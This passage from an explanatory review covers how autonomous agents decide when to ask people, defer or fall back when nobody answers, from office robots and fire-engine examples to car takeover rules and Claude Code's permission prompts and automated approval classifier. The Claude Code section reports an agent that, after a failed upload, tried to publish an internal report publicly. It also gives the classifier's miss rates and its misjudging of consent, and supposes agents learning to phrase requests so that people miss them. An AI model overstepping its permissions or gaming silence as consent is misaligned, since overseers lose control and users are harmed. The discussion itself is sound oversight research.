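If α is 0.7 and η is 0.9, the robot gets a correct answer 63 per cent of the time, a wrong one 7 per cent and no answer 30 per cent. Each answer also carries a penalty, which the robot knows in advance. The planner weighs these probabilities and the penalty against distance, so it may choose a longer corridor where more people are likely to help.

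The robot updates its estimates of α and η after each request and sometimes takes a random action to gather more data. It recalculates its plan only when a statistical test shows that the replies differ from what it expected by more than chance would explain.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two people. The robot chose a path to one of them, could ask where it was, and then made a final move worth +10 or −10. The people were available 70 and 40 per cent of the time, and the robot estimated 67 and 41. It recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, while earlier methods had needed at least a thousand on problems of similar size. The table shows the average rewards.

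| Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Only explores | −0.215 |
| Sometimes explores | 3.021 |
| Always follows its current plan | 4.742 |
| Knows the true availability and accuracy | 5.577 |

The robot that always followed its plan earned more on average than the one that sometimes explored. Rosenthal and colleagues prefer the exploring robot, because the other did very badly whenever it first chose the path with the less available person. A robot that never asked anyone would make the wrong final move one time in four and earn 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, so in this test exploration lost more than good advice could gain. As printed, the algorithm also explores more as time goes on, which is the reverse of usual practice and may have lowered the exploring robot's reward.

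The robot that always followed its plan also learned very slowly. It initially assumed that nobody was available, so its first plan included no requests and it had little chance to discover its mistake.

The model assumes that each person's availability and accuracy stay fixed, and that an unanswered request does no harm because it hasn't bothered anyone. The second assumption may be reasonable in an office corridor, but a fire engine loses time waiting whether or not the commander replies.

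A robot that is unsure of its location may also attribute silence to the wrong person. If it considers itself equally likely to be outside the office of someone who always answers or someone who never does, it counts half of each silence against each person. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may therefore never reach the true values.

Later planners have kept some of these simplifications. *HARPS* (2021) gives the robot fixed values for people's availability and accuracy in advance, and does not account for people confusing similar answers more often than dissimilar ones. The more detailed model in *When To Seek Help* (2024) treats the person's trust in the robot as a hidden state that changes with experience, so the same request can get a different response later.

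### Learning how much autonomy a person allows

If an agent predicts only how a person will respond, it doesn't have to determine who was right. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. In its four-level example, a person can do the action by hand, approve it beforehand, supervise the agent and override it if necessary, or leave the agent alone.

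For each situation, the agent keeps an estimate of how likely the person is to give each response, such as approval or an override. It also has a list of the autonomy levels it may use in that situation. Basich and colleagues define the agent's competence as the level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds.

Suppose that approving a fire engine's route takes the commander two minutes. Supervising it takes half a minute, plus five minutes whenever the commander has to override. If *q* is the chance of an override, supervision takes less time when

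0.5 + 5*q* < 2,

which is when *q* is below 0.3. The agent has to learn *q*, but it cannot learn how often the commander overrides without trying supervision. Basich and colleagues therefore let it explore new levels, provided that a person first gives permission.

In their main experiment, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus. It had to cross roads and get through coloured doors, and the colours meant different things in different buildings. The table gives the percentage of actions at each level when the robot repeated a single delivery.

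| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does it | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Approval first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

By episode 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot was using the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation it could still meet. The share across all situations was about 90 per cent, because the robot no longer encountered some of them. When its deliveries varied, that share rose to nearly 100 per cent, but this took 450 episodes and about 375 responses.

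Basich and colleagues proved that the agent will eventually find the best level of autonomy if the person nearly always gives the same response to the same request, the pattern of responses stays stable, and the agent keeps meeting every situation. The person must also be willing to allow the best level and the steps that lead to it.

A person's consistent responses can look random to an agent that is missing information. If a robot can open doors it pushes but not doors it pulls, a sensible supervisor will approve only the first kind. A robot that can't tell the doors apart sees no pattern in the approvals and refusals, so it may keep asking about every door. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) uses human feedback to look for the missing feature. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) develops a method that divides situations more finely until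 the agent can predict the responses better.

Careless responses are a more serious problem, because the agent learns what the person permits, whether or not the person is right to permit it. A commander who approves every route without looking would teach the engine that it can drive unsupervised. A commander who underestimates the engine would keep it at a low level of autonomy even if it drove well.

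### Learning which cases to hand over

In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases both how to decide and when to leave the decision to an expert. Madras and colleagues (2018) introduced the approach. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method that leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

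For each case *x*, the correct answer is *y*, the program's answer is *h*(*x*) and the expert's answer is *m*. The program sets *r*(*x*) to 1 if it defers and 0 if it decides. The aim is to minimise the average number of mistakes by whichever of the two decides:

E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × 1{*m* ≠ *y*}].

Each term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the program's best answer. This is again the one-shot comparison of decision quality with no wait cost, but Mozannar and Sontag show that a cost for consulting the expert is easy to add.

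A count of mistakes is a poor guide for training, since a small change to the program usually leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program gives every answer a share *p* of a total of 1, and training minimises

−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} log *p*(defer).

The first term rewards the program for favouring the correct answer, and the second rewards it for favouring deferral when the expert was right. Suppose three fires have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the right choice, and the commander would choose correctly with probability 0.7. The best shares are these four probabilities divided by 1 + 0.7, which gives 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06 for the fires and 0.41 for deferring. Deferring should have the largest share, as it does here, because the commander is more likely to choose correctly (0.7) than any one fire is to be the right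 choice (at most 0.6).

Training both parts together also lets a simple program specialise. If the commander is very good at judging fires near hospitals, the program can be less accurate on those fires and more accurate on the cases the commander gets wrong. A program trained without regard to the commander would end up moderately accurate across all cases.

The method needs past cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one, so someone must first fill any gaps like those in the fire engine's records. It also assumes that the expert will keep making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate.

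### Experts who get tired

The assumption that a person's accuracy stays constant often fails. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues compared the standard method with one that uses the expert's recent record and position in a sequence of cases. The task was to sort small pictures into ten categories. The experts were simulated, and their accuracy changed to match that of three real people who had labelled such pictures.

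| Person simulated | Standard method, % correct | Method that tracks the expert, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9 | 94.8 |

When the researchers replayed each person's 200 real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The new method also did better in a second test, on chest X-rays, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the difference between the methods visible.

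Most of the improvement came from learning when people tend to tire. Without information about whether the expert's recent answers were right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell, adding as much as 0.58 points for one annotator. A fire service could therefore gain something from knowing how accuracy changes over a shift, even if it rarely finds out whether a particular order was right.

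### Experts with limited time

The basic rule defers every case on which the expert is more likely to be right, even if ten fire engines defer at once. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases each expert receives in each batch, such as a day's work. A monthly limit would still allow the whole month's cases to arrive on one day. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing such systems, also makes some experts absent from each batch.

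If the commander can answer only three of the ten engines, the team should choose the three for which the commander has the largest advantage. In practice, each engine could ask only if that advantage exceeds a minimum that rises when the commander is busy. Most of this research sets the rule from stored data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead estimates each agent's abilities during the work, with limits on each agent's long-run workload.

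*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the queue for human review. In its setup, a language model answers questions and can send any of them to human experts, who are always right but may have a backlog. The system should send a question to an expert when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes, both for that question and for later ones.

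In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 0.35 chance of completing a review in any round. At the very end of a run, with nobody in the queue, a deferred question has an expected cost of

0.25 + 0.03 × 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 0.31,

so the system should defer only if the model's answer is less than 69 per cent likely to be right. Earlier in the run, or with a longer queue, its accuracy would have to be lower still to justify deferring.

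#### Confidence in a language model's answers

To apply that threshold, the system needs an estimate of how reliable each answer is. An agent's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, and similarly at other levels. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by having a model answer each question 20 times and counting how many of the answers agreed.

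Calibration depended on the type of question. On school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) was close to calibrated, while a larger one (4 billion) was underconfident when few answers agreed and overconfident when most did. On medical exam questions, agreement was almost useless for predicting accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. Below full agreement, both models' accuracy barely varied with the level of agreement.

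Both models are small, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current systems, but trusting a bad score made results much worse. Saketos and colleagues measured each method's extra cost relative to a method given the true accuracy at every level of agreement. On the medical questions, a system that took the scores at face value had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best method that learned from expert reviews. On the mathematics questions, the two approaches worked about equally well.

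An agent needs more than calibrated confidence to choose which questions to ask. A model that was right 79 per cent of the time and gave every answer 79 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the agent couldn't use that confidence to choose which answers to refer to a person.

### Agents that stop asking

An agent that decides it no longer needs a person stops getting information that could change that decision. In another of Basich and colleagues' simulations, a car learned to pass obstacles unsupervised after fewer than 60 responses, and then received no more. If the simulated supervisor had later become worried about its driving, the car could not have detected this.

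The agent's ability to learn about its own accuracy and the expert's depends on which results it can see. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a setting in which the agent sees the outcome of every case but must pay a fee to see the expert's answer. It can therefore keep checking its own accuracy, but it learns about the expert only when it pays. In the system Saketos and colleagues studied, the agent learns whether its own answer was right only if it defers.

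An agent that relies on simple averages can fail to correct an early overestimate. Suppose a language model answers some kind of question correctly 60 per cent of the time, which is too low to accept. If the first answer that an expert reviews happens to be right, the average is 100 per cent, and the agent accepts every later answer of that kind without correcting its estimate.

#### Cautious estimates

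Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy still plausible given the evidence. With little evidence, that figure is low, so the agent defers and collects more. In a run of 100,000 questions, their formula would require 39 correct answers in a row before the agent accepted an answer that had to be 69 per cent reliable. This caution adds a lot of cost, and a less cautious version had as little as a quarter of the extra cost.

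An agent that needs to learn about a person should start with a generous estimate of that person. If it underestimates a commander's accuracy, it will ask the commander less often and may never discover its mistake. Underestimating its own accuracy leads it to ask more.

The method also depends on the experts always being right. In the earlier example of two fires, the commander is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 80 per cent, and they agree in 74 per cent of cases. If the agent treated the commander's answers as the truth, it would estimate its own accuracy at 74 per cent, which is six points too low.

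#### Test requests

Cautious estimates stabilize once the agent has enough evidence, so the agent can miss a later change in the person's speed or accuracy. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check.

Suppose the engine is right 70 per cent of the time and its tired commander 60 per cent. The engine makes every decision except one in 20, which it leaves to the commander as a test. These tests add one mistake per 200 decisions. If the commander recovers to 90 per cent, the next ten tests take 200 decisions, during which the engine makes about 38 more mistakes than the commander would have made. Testing one decision in five would cut the delay to 50 decisions and the avoidable mistakes to eight, but it would add four mistakes per 200 decisions while the commander was still tired.

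Ten tests are also weak evidence. If the engine starts asking again when at least nine of the ten answers are right, it will resume asking a recovered commander 74 per cent of the time and mistakenly resume asking a tired one 5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the engine learns which answers were right. Otherwise, the tests measure only whether the commander replies and how soon.

To test the commander without delaying the team, an engine could choose a fire itself and later ask the commander to choose from the same information, without revealing the outcome. This would fill in the missing record of what the commander would have said. But it would measure how well the commander decides with time to think, rather than with nine other engines waiting. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of a person's accuracy to monitor that person, and recommend using the records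 only for decisions about deferral.

#### People who lose practice

A person's speed and accuracy may change because the agent has stopped asking for input. Drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt than on their first, so a commander who never chooses between fires may become slower or less accurate through lack of practice. The agent would then measure the decline correctly and ask even less. Mirsky and colleagues argue that tests of human-agent systems should measure whether people keep their skills outside the assisted task, because good results on the task can hide excessive dependence on the agent.

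The office robot's model and the learning-to-defer methods described here omit this effect, because they treat accuracy as fixed or as varying with time, not with how often the agent asks. Regular test requests could give the commander some practice, but only at the kind of decision the agent hands over. If the agent tests the commander only in quiet periods, when questions are less disruptive, the commander gets no practice at choosing between fires under pressure.

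## What an agent should do when nobody answers

Some of an agent's requests will get no answer, however well it estimates its commander's speed and accuracy. The time-out sets when the agent stops waiting, and the fallback action is what it does next. In the strategies described so far, the agent usually took back the decision and made it alone. But it has other options, and it may not have the authority to make some decisions itself.

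### The possible fallback actions

| Fallback action | In the fire case | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Choose a fire and drive to it | Delay does a lot of harm, and a mistake does little or is easy to undo | The agent makes a mistake that nobody can undo |
| Wait | Stay at the junction with the request open | Delay does little harm and an answer is likely soon | The answer never comes |
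| Stop | Give up the task until someone restarts it | Nobody depends on the agent's work | Somebody did depend on it |
| Move to a safe state | Pull back from a wall that may fall, but keep the hoses supplied | Carrying on and stopping dead are both dangerous | The safe state is out of reach or does not last |
| Take a reversible partial step | Drive as far as the road to both fires is the same | Some of the work is useful whatever the answer | The step is harder to undo than it looked |
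| Ask someone else | Call the deputy commander | Another person has the knowledge and the authority | That person is slow too |

The choice depends on how much harm delay does, how much harm a wrong action does, and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose that the person would give the right answer in the end. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's own plan is wrong, *h* the harm if it is, *c* the loss per minute of delay and *w* the expected further wait. The team gets the same benefit from a good plan either way, so acting now is better than waiting when

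*q* × *h* < *c* × *w*.

In the earlier firebreak example, knocking down the house had a 0.3 chance of losing five buildings, so *q* × *h* is 1.5. If the fire destroys half a building per minute and the agent expects to wait two more minutes, *c* × *w* is 1.0, so it should keep waiting. If it expects to wait four, *c* × *w* is 2.0, so it should knock the house down.

When the agent can undo a mistake, *h* shrinks to the loss from undoing it, plus any damage done before someone notices. If turning back from the wrong street loses 0.2 buildings, a 0.3 chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.06 buildings. The fire destroys that much in about seven seconds, so an agent should hardly wait before setting off, even if it should wait several minutes before demolishing anything.

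The rule will justify almost any action, including an irreversible one, if the silence lasts long enough, because the expected wait can grow without limit while *q* × *h* stays the same. The result is also only as good as the agent's estimate of *q*, which nobody is there to correct.

### When stopping is safe and when it is dangerous

Suppose a software agent is tidying a company's file store overnight and asks for permission to delete 4,000 old files. If nobody answers, the agent can safely stop, because the files will stay as they are unless it acts. The company pays for another night's storage, and somebody can approve the deletion in the morning.

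Suppose a fire engine is pumping water to a crew inside a burning building. Its agent asks the commander whether to connect to a different hydrant, and no answer comes. If the designers had made stopping the fallback for every unanswered question, the engine would cut off the crew's water, an action that could kill them.

A better fallback is to keep pumping and tell the crew directly, but the water may run out. If the engine has 1,800 litres left and pumps 450 litres a minute, it runs dry in four minutes. If the crew needs two minutes to get out, the agent has to warn them within the first two. The engine's agent therefore has a new deadline as soon as it stops waiting for the commander, unlike the agent in the file store, which can leave its question open all night.

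### An unanswered takeover request in a car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires carmakers to build a fixed fallback into automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. Drivers can use these systems only on roads, such as motorways, that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited the systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

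The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the system can't handle an event that is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time since the request | What the system must do |
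|---|---|
| 0 s | Keep driving, give a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and switch off films and other distractions on the car's displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include a vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and slow the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
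| After the car has stopped | Switch off and leave the car where it is until a person moves it |

The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre by holding the wheel and paying attention to the road. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without asking the driver.

In the notation of transfer-of-control strategies, the rule is H(10) followed by a stop. The ten seconds are a minimum, slightly longer than the average budget of about 8.7 seconds in the takeover studies that Liang and colleagues compared. A car travelling at a constant 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and then needs another 160 to stop at the normal braking limit. For a planned event, the system would therefore have to ask the driver to take over more than half a kilometre ahead.

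To make silence less likely, the regulation also requires the system to check on the driver before it needs an answer. The system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a transition demand after 15 seconds without a suitable response.

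#### What the rule assumes about a safe stop

The rule assumes that the automation keeps working while it waits. A driver could lose consciousness just after the system has found the signs it needs. At 130 km/h, the car might then drive for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the transition demand and another 10 before the manoeuvre, then take 9 to stop. That is just over a minute with nobody able to take over. This delay is reasonable if the problem is an unresponsive driver and the road ahead is clear, but less so if the system asked because its own sensors were failing. The exception for severe failures addresses that case.

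The rule is also based on the assumption that a stationary car is safer than one that carries on without an available driver. The system must stop where the risk is lowest, as far as the circumstances allow. This can include the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane, so a safe stopping place isn't guaranteed. To be approved for speeds above 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Without that ability, a car would have to stop in its own lane, with traffic approaching from behind at motorway speed.

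The type of road supports the assumption, because nobody should be walking there and all traffic on that side moves in one direction. The assumption would not hold for a stop on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. The rule also leaves the rescue to others, so if the driver is unconscious, the car stays stopped with its hazard lights on until someone arrives.

Some cars have no driver to ask. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a separate regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case for the system. In such a car, the safe stop has to cover every situation that the automation can't handle, rather than serve as a rare last resort for when a driver is inattentive.

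### Agents that run code and use online services

A language-model agent that writes software faces the same choice many times an hour. It can read and edit files, run commands and send data to other services, and its user may be in a meeting or asleep. More data are public for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than for any other.

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, which holds up an action until the user approves or refuses it. Claude Code originally asked by default before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user with that setting can't start a large task and walk away. In the notation above, each prompt is H, a request with no time-out. If the user doesn't answer, both the action and the rest of the task wait.

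Users can reduce the number of prompts by approving a class of actions in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read and search files freely because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without asking, because the user can review the edits through version control. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through a further check.

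Classes of this kind work only if every action in them is harmless or reversible. A rule that lets the agent run Python, for example, lets it do anything a Python program can do. Whether the user can undo an action may also depend on when the agent takes it. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project to a saved version and destroys any unsaved work, so it is harmless only if the user has saved everything. Anthropic's software now checks for unsaved work before judging such a command.

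#### Automated approval

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model decides whether to approve commands in place of the user. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action. The designers hide the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. With both passes, mistaken blocks fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

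When the software blocks an agent, it gives the reason and the agent looks for a safer route, so a mistaken block usually adds one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the software ends the process.

A fallback can be riskier than the original action. In one incident inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Publishing would have been much harder to undo than the original upload, because anyone who had read the report would still know what it said after it was deleted.

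#### Plans and open questions

An agent can also ask the user to approve a whole plan before it starts. The user answers once and can then leave. But a plan can't cover everything. Approval of "tidy up the repository" doesn't settle whether the agent may delete a colleague's work, so the agent still needs a fallback for whatever the plan left out.

With an asynchronous request, the agent leaves a question for the user and works on something else while it waits. Suppose a task takes an hour and a question comes up after 10 minutes. Of the remaining 50 minutes of work, 30 do not depend on the answer, which arrives 40 minutes after the question. An agent that only waits finishes after 10 + 40 + 50 = 100 minutes, while one that does the independent work during the wait finishes after 10 + 40 + 20 = 70 minutes.

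The files may have changed by the time the user says yes, so the agent has to check that the approval still applies. If the user approved deleting 4,000 files and there are now 4,200, the agent needs to request approval for the extra 200.

The fallback should also depend on what the agent was asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The table lists the most common reasons and a possible fallback for each.

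| Why the agent stopped | Share | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Build one in a separate copy that is easy to discard |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Run whatever tests it already has permission to run |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | Do the part that every reading has in common |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | Work on something else, and do not look for another way in |
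| To get approval for an action | 11% | Leave the action undone |

### How often people approve, interrupt or switch off prompts

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent. Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. About 62 per cent had at some time switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

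People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

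Switching from permission prompts to automatic approval with the option to interrupt means that a user's silence counts as consent to every action instead of refusal. Cummings and Mitchell's most automated drones also treated silence as consent, firing unless the operator objected. The interruption figures suggest that some experienced users are watching, but they come only from moments when somebody was, so they don't show what happens when nobody is.

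#### What would show careless review

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and a careful user refuses the 30 bad ones, that user approves 97 per cent. A user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only about one of the bad ones.

A researcher needs requests with known right answers to tell these users apart. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

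Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The later figure is close to the 3 per cent that the random refuser would catch, which is good evidence that review had become a habit. This also fits the earlier evidence on overload and automation bias.

Having a person check commands after the classifier would have helped little. People refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so adding them would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. There is more reason to keep a person who knows something the classifier doesn't, such as which server the customers are using.

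The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Developers reviewing their own company's systems might be more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that did well. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his blog, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

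Anthropic separately compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. One explanation is that people read a plan because it comes once and concerns something they care about. Another is that plans involve more matters of taste, so even someone who reads everything with equal care would find more to reject. Planting a serious fault in some of the plans would help to distinguish between these explanations.

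In a study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To show that an agent asks well, a study would also have to measure how useful its questions are. A fairer test would give agents the same tasks with and without the chance to ask, then compare the results and the time people spent answering.

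### Reusing transfer-of-control methods

Most of these designs use fixed rules, such as always asking about a certain kind of command or giving up after three blocks. Transfer-of-control strategies and RIAACT instead weigh the value of an answer against the harm of waiting for it. In a November 2026 paper for the autonomous-agents research community (AAMAS), Mirsky and colleagues propose using such methods to decide when language-model agents should act, request information, seek authorisation or return control.

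Mirsky and colleagues base their case on the similarity of the problems. People often tell an agent what result they want but say much less about which decisions it may make on the way. Agents also have to allow for slow answers and for actions already under way when an answer comes. Older research explicitly models both. Mirsky and colleagues name four things that the older models must take into account, and they do not claim that the models would work unchanged.

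*Uncertain tool outcomes.* Scerri and colleagues assign each decision an expected value and don't treat carrying it out as a separate problem. But an online service may fail to respond after an agent has submitted a payment. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, it may not have paid at all. The best fallback may be to check whether the payment went through, an action that the original strategies do not include.

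*Reversibility.* A strategy ends when someone decides, and nobody can change the decision. An agent that can save a draft, test a change on a copy or undo an edit has more choices than A and H. These extra choices can be worth far more than a better time-out, as the rule at the start of this section shows.

*Permissions.* In the original model, the agent can give control to anyone able to make the decision, and can usually take it back. But an agent may be able to delete a database without being permitted to. Penalizing unauthorized actions is a poor substitute for prohibiting them, because a high enough wait cost will outweigh any finite penalty. The constraints that office users gave their Electric Elves agents are closer to what is needed. Mirsky and colleagues similarly want users to be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action.

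In the older models, the agent is given the distribution of human response times, but a coding agent's user may answer in seconds, after lunch or not until Monday. The agent would need to learn when the user tends to reply or, before starting, ask when they expect to be away.

Mirsky and colleagues also recommend that the software keep a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the state of the task. If a request times out, the agent can see that a colleague is waiting for the result and tell them, instead of just calling the model again. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of an agent built this way. An early test could compare a planned time-out and fallback with the fixed rules on the same tasks, with users who are sometimes away.

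### Whether silence can grant authority

One view is that an agent should never treat silence as permission. Auto mode comes close to this, because under its instructions anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier should block the most sensitive actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even when the user asks for them. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

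A good argument for the strict view is that an agent learns little from silence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a user would object to an action. Among users who have seen the request, 80 per cent of those who object reply before the time-out, but only 50 per cent of those who agree do. If the user is known to have seen the request, silence lowers the chance of an objection to 4 per cent. If there is an even chance that the user has not seen it, silence lowers the chance only to 8 per cent. If the user is away, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

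Treating silence as permission would also reward bad requests. An agent that asked at three in the morning, or buried its question in a long message, would get more freedom than one that asked clearly at noon. Even without bad intent, an agent trained to finish its tasks might learn to make the kinds of requests people tend to miss. Anyone able to block the agent's messages could also give it permission by doing so.

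There is some direct evidence that software misjudges consent. Anthropic examined the overreaching actions that auto mode had missed and found that the classifier had identified the danger in most of them. It had wrongly treated the user as having agreed, for instance because a vague earlier request seemed to cover the action. A system that misjudges consent from what the user wrote would probably do so more often when it has to guess at a reply the user never wrote.

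One argument against the strict view is that halting useful work can waste a lot of time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. If an agent stops for permission five minutes into an overnight task, the user may lose the whole night. Anthropic also reports that people on team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review, but those who chose it may already have been more productive.

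Agents can do most of that work without an answer. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions without seeing the full systems in which the agents worked. An agent that paused only for irreversible actions would rarely pause at any given step, but if such actions were spread at random, a task with 200 steps would have an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one. Long tasks therefore need a fallback even if the agent pauses only for irreversible actions.

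The strict view also becomes harmful when it requires an agent to stand still wherever it is. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion, even though they acted only within the authority they had been given.

The two views conflict less if people decide beforehand what an agent should do when nobody answers. A user can tell an agent to fix failing tests overnight, put each fix in a separate copy and leave the live website alone. The agent then follows the user's instruction rather than guessing what silence means. UN Regulation No. 157 also sets a rule in advance for cars, which must stop rather than continue the journey if the driver does not respond. When nobody has authorised an irreversible action, the agent should leave it undone if that is safe, and otherwise move to a safe state that its designers chose in advance.

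Advance permission covers only what somebody foresaw. The fire engine's agent may judge that a roof is about to fall on a crew whose commander has stopped answering, and have no instruction that fits. It can warn the crew without anyone's permission, since a false alarm does little lasting harm. But if the only way to save the crew is to knock down an occupied house, an agent that follows the strict rule may let the crew die, while one that follows the calculation at the start of this section may kill the occupants because it was wrong about the roof. A fire service that wanted its engines to knock down the house in such a case would have to say so before the fire and accept responsibility for the result.
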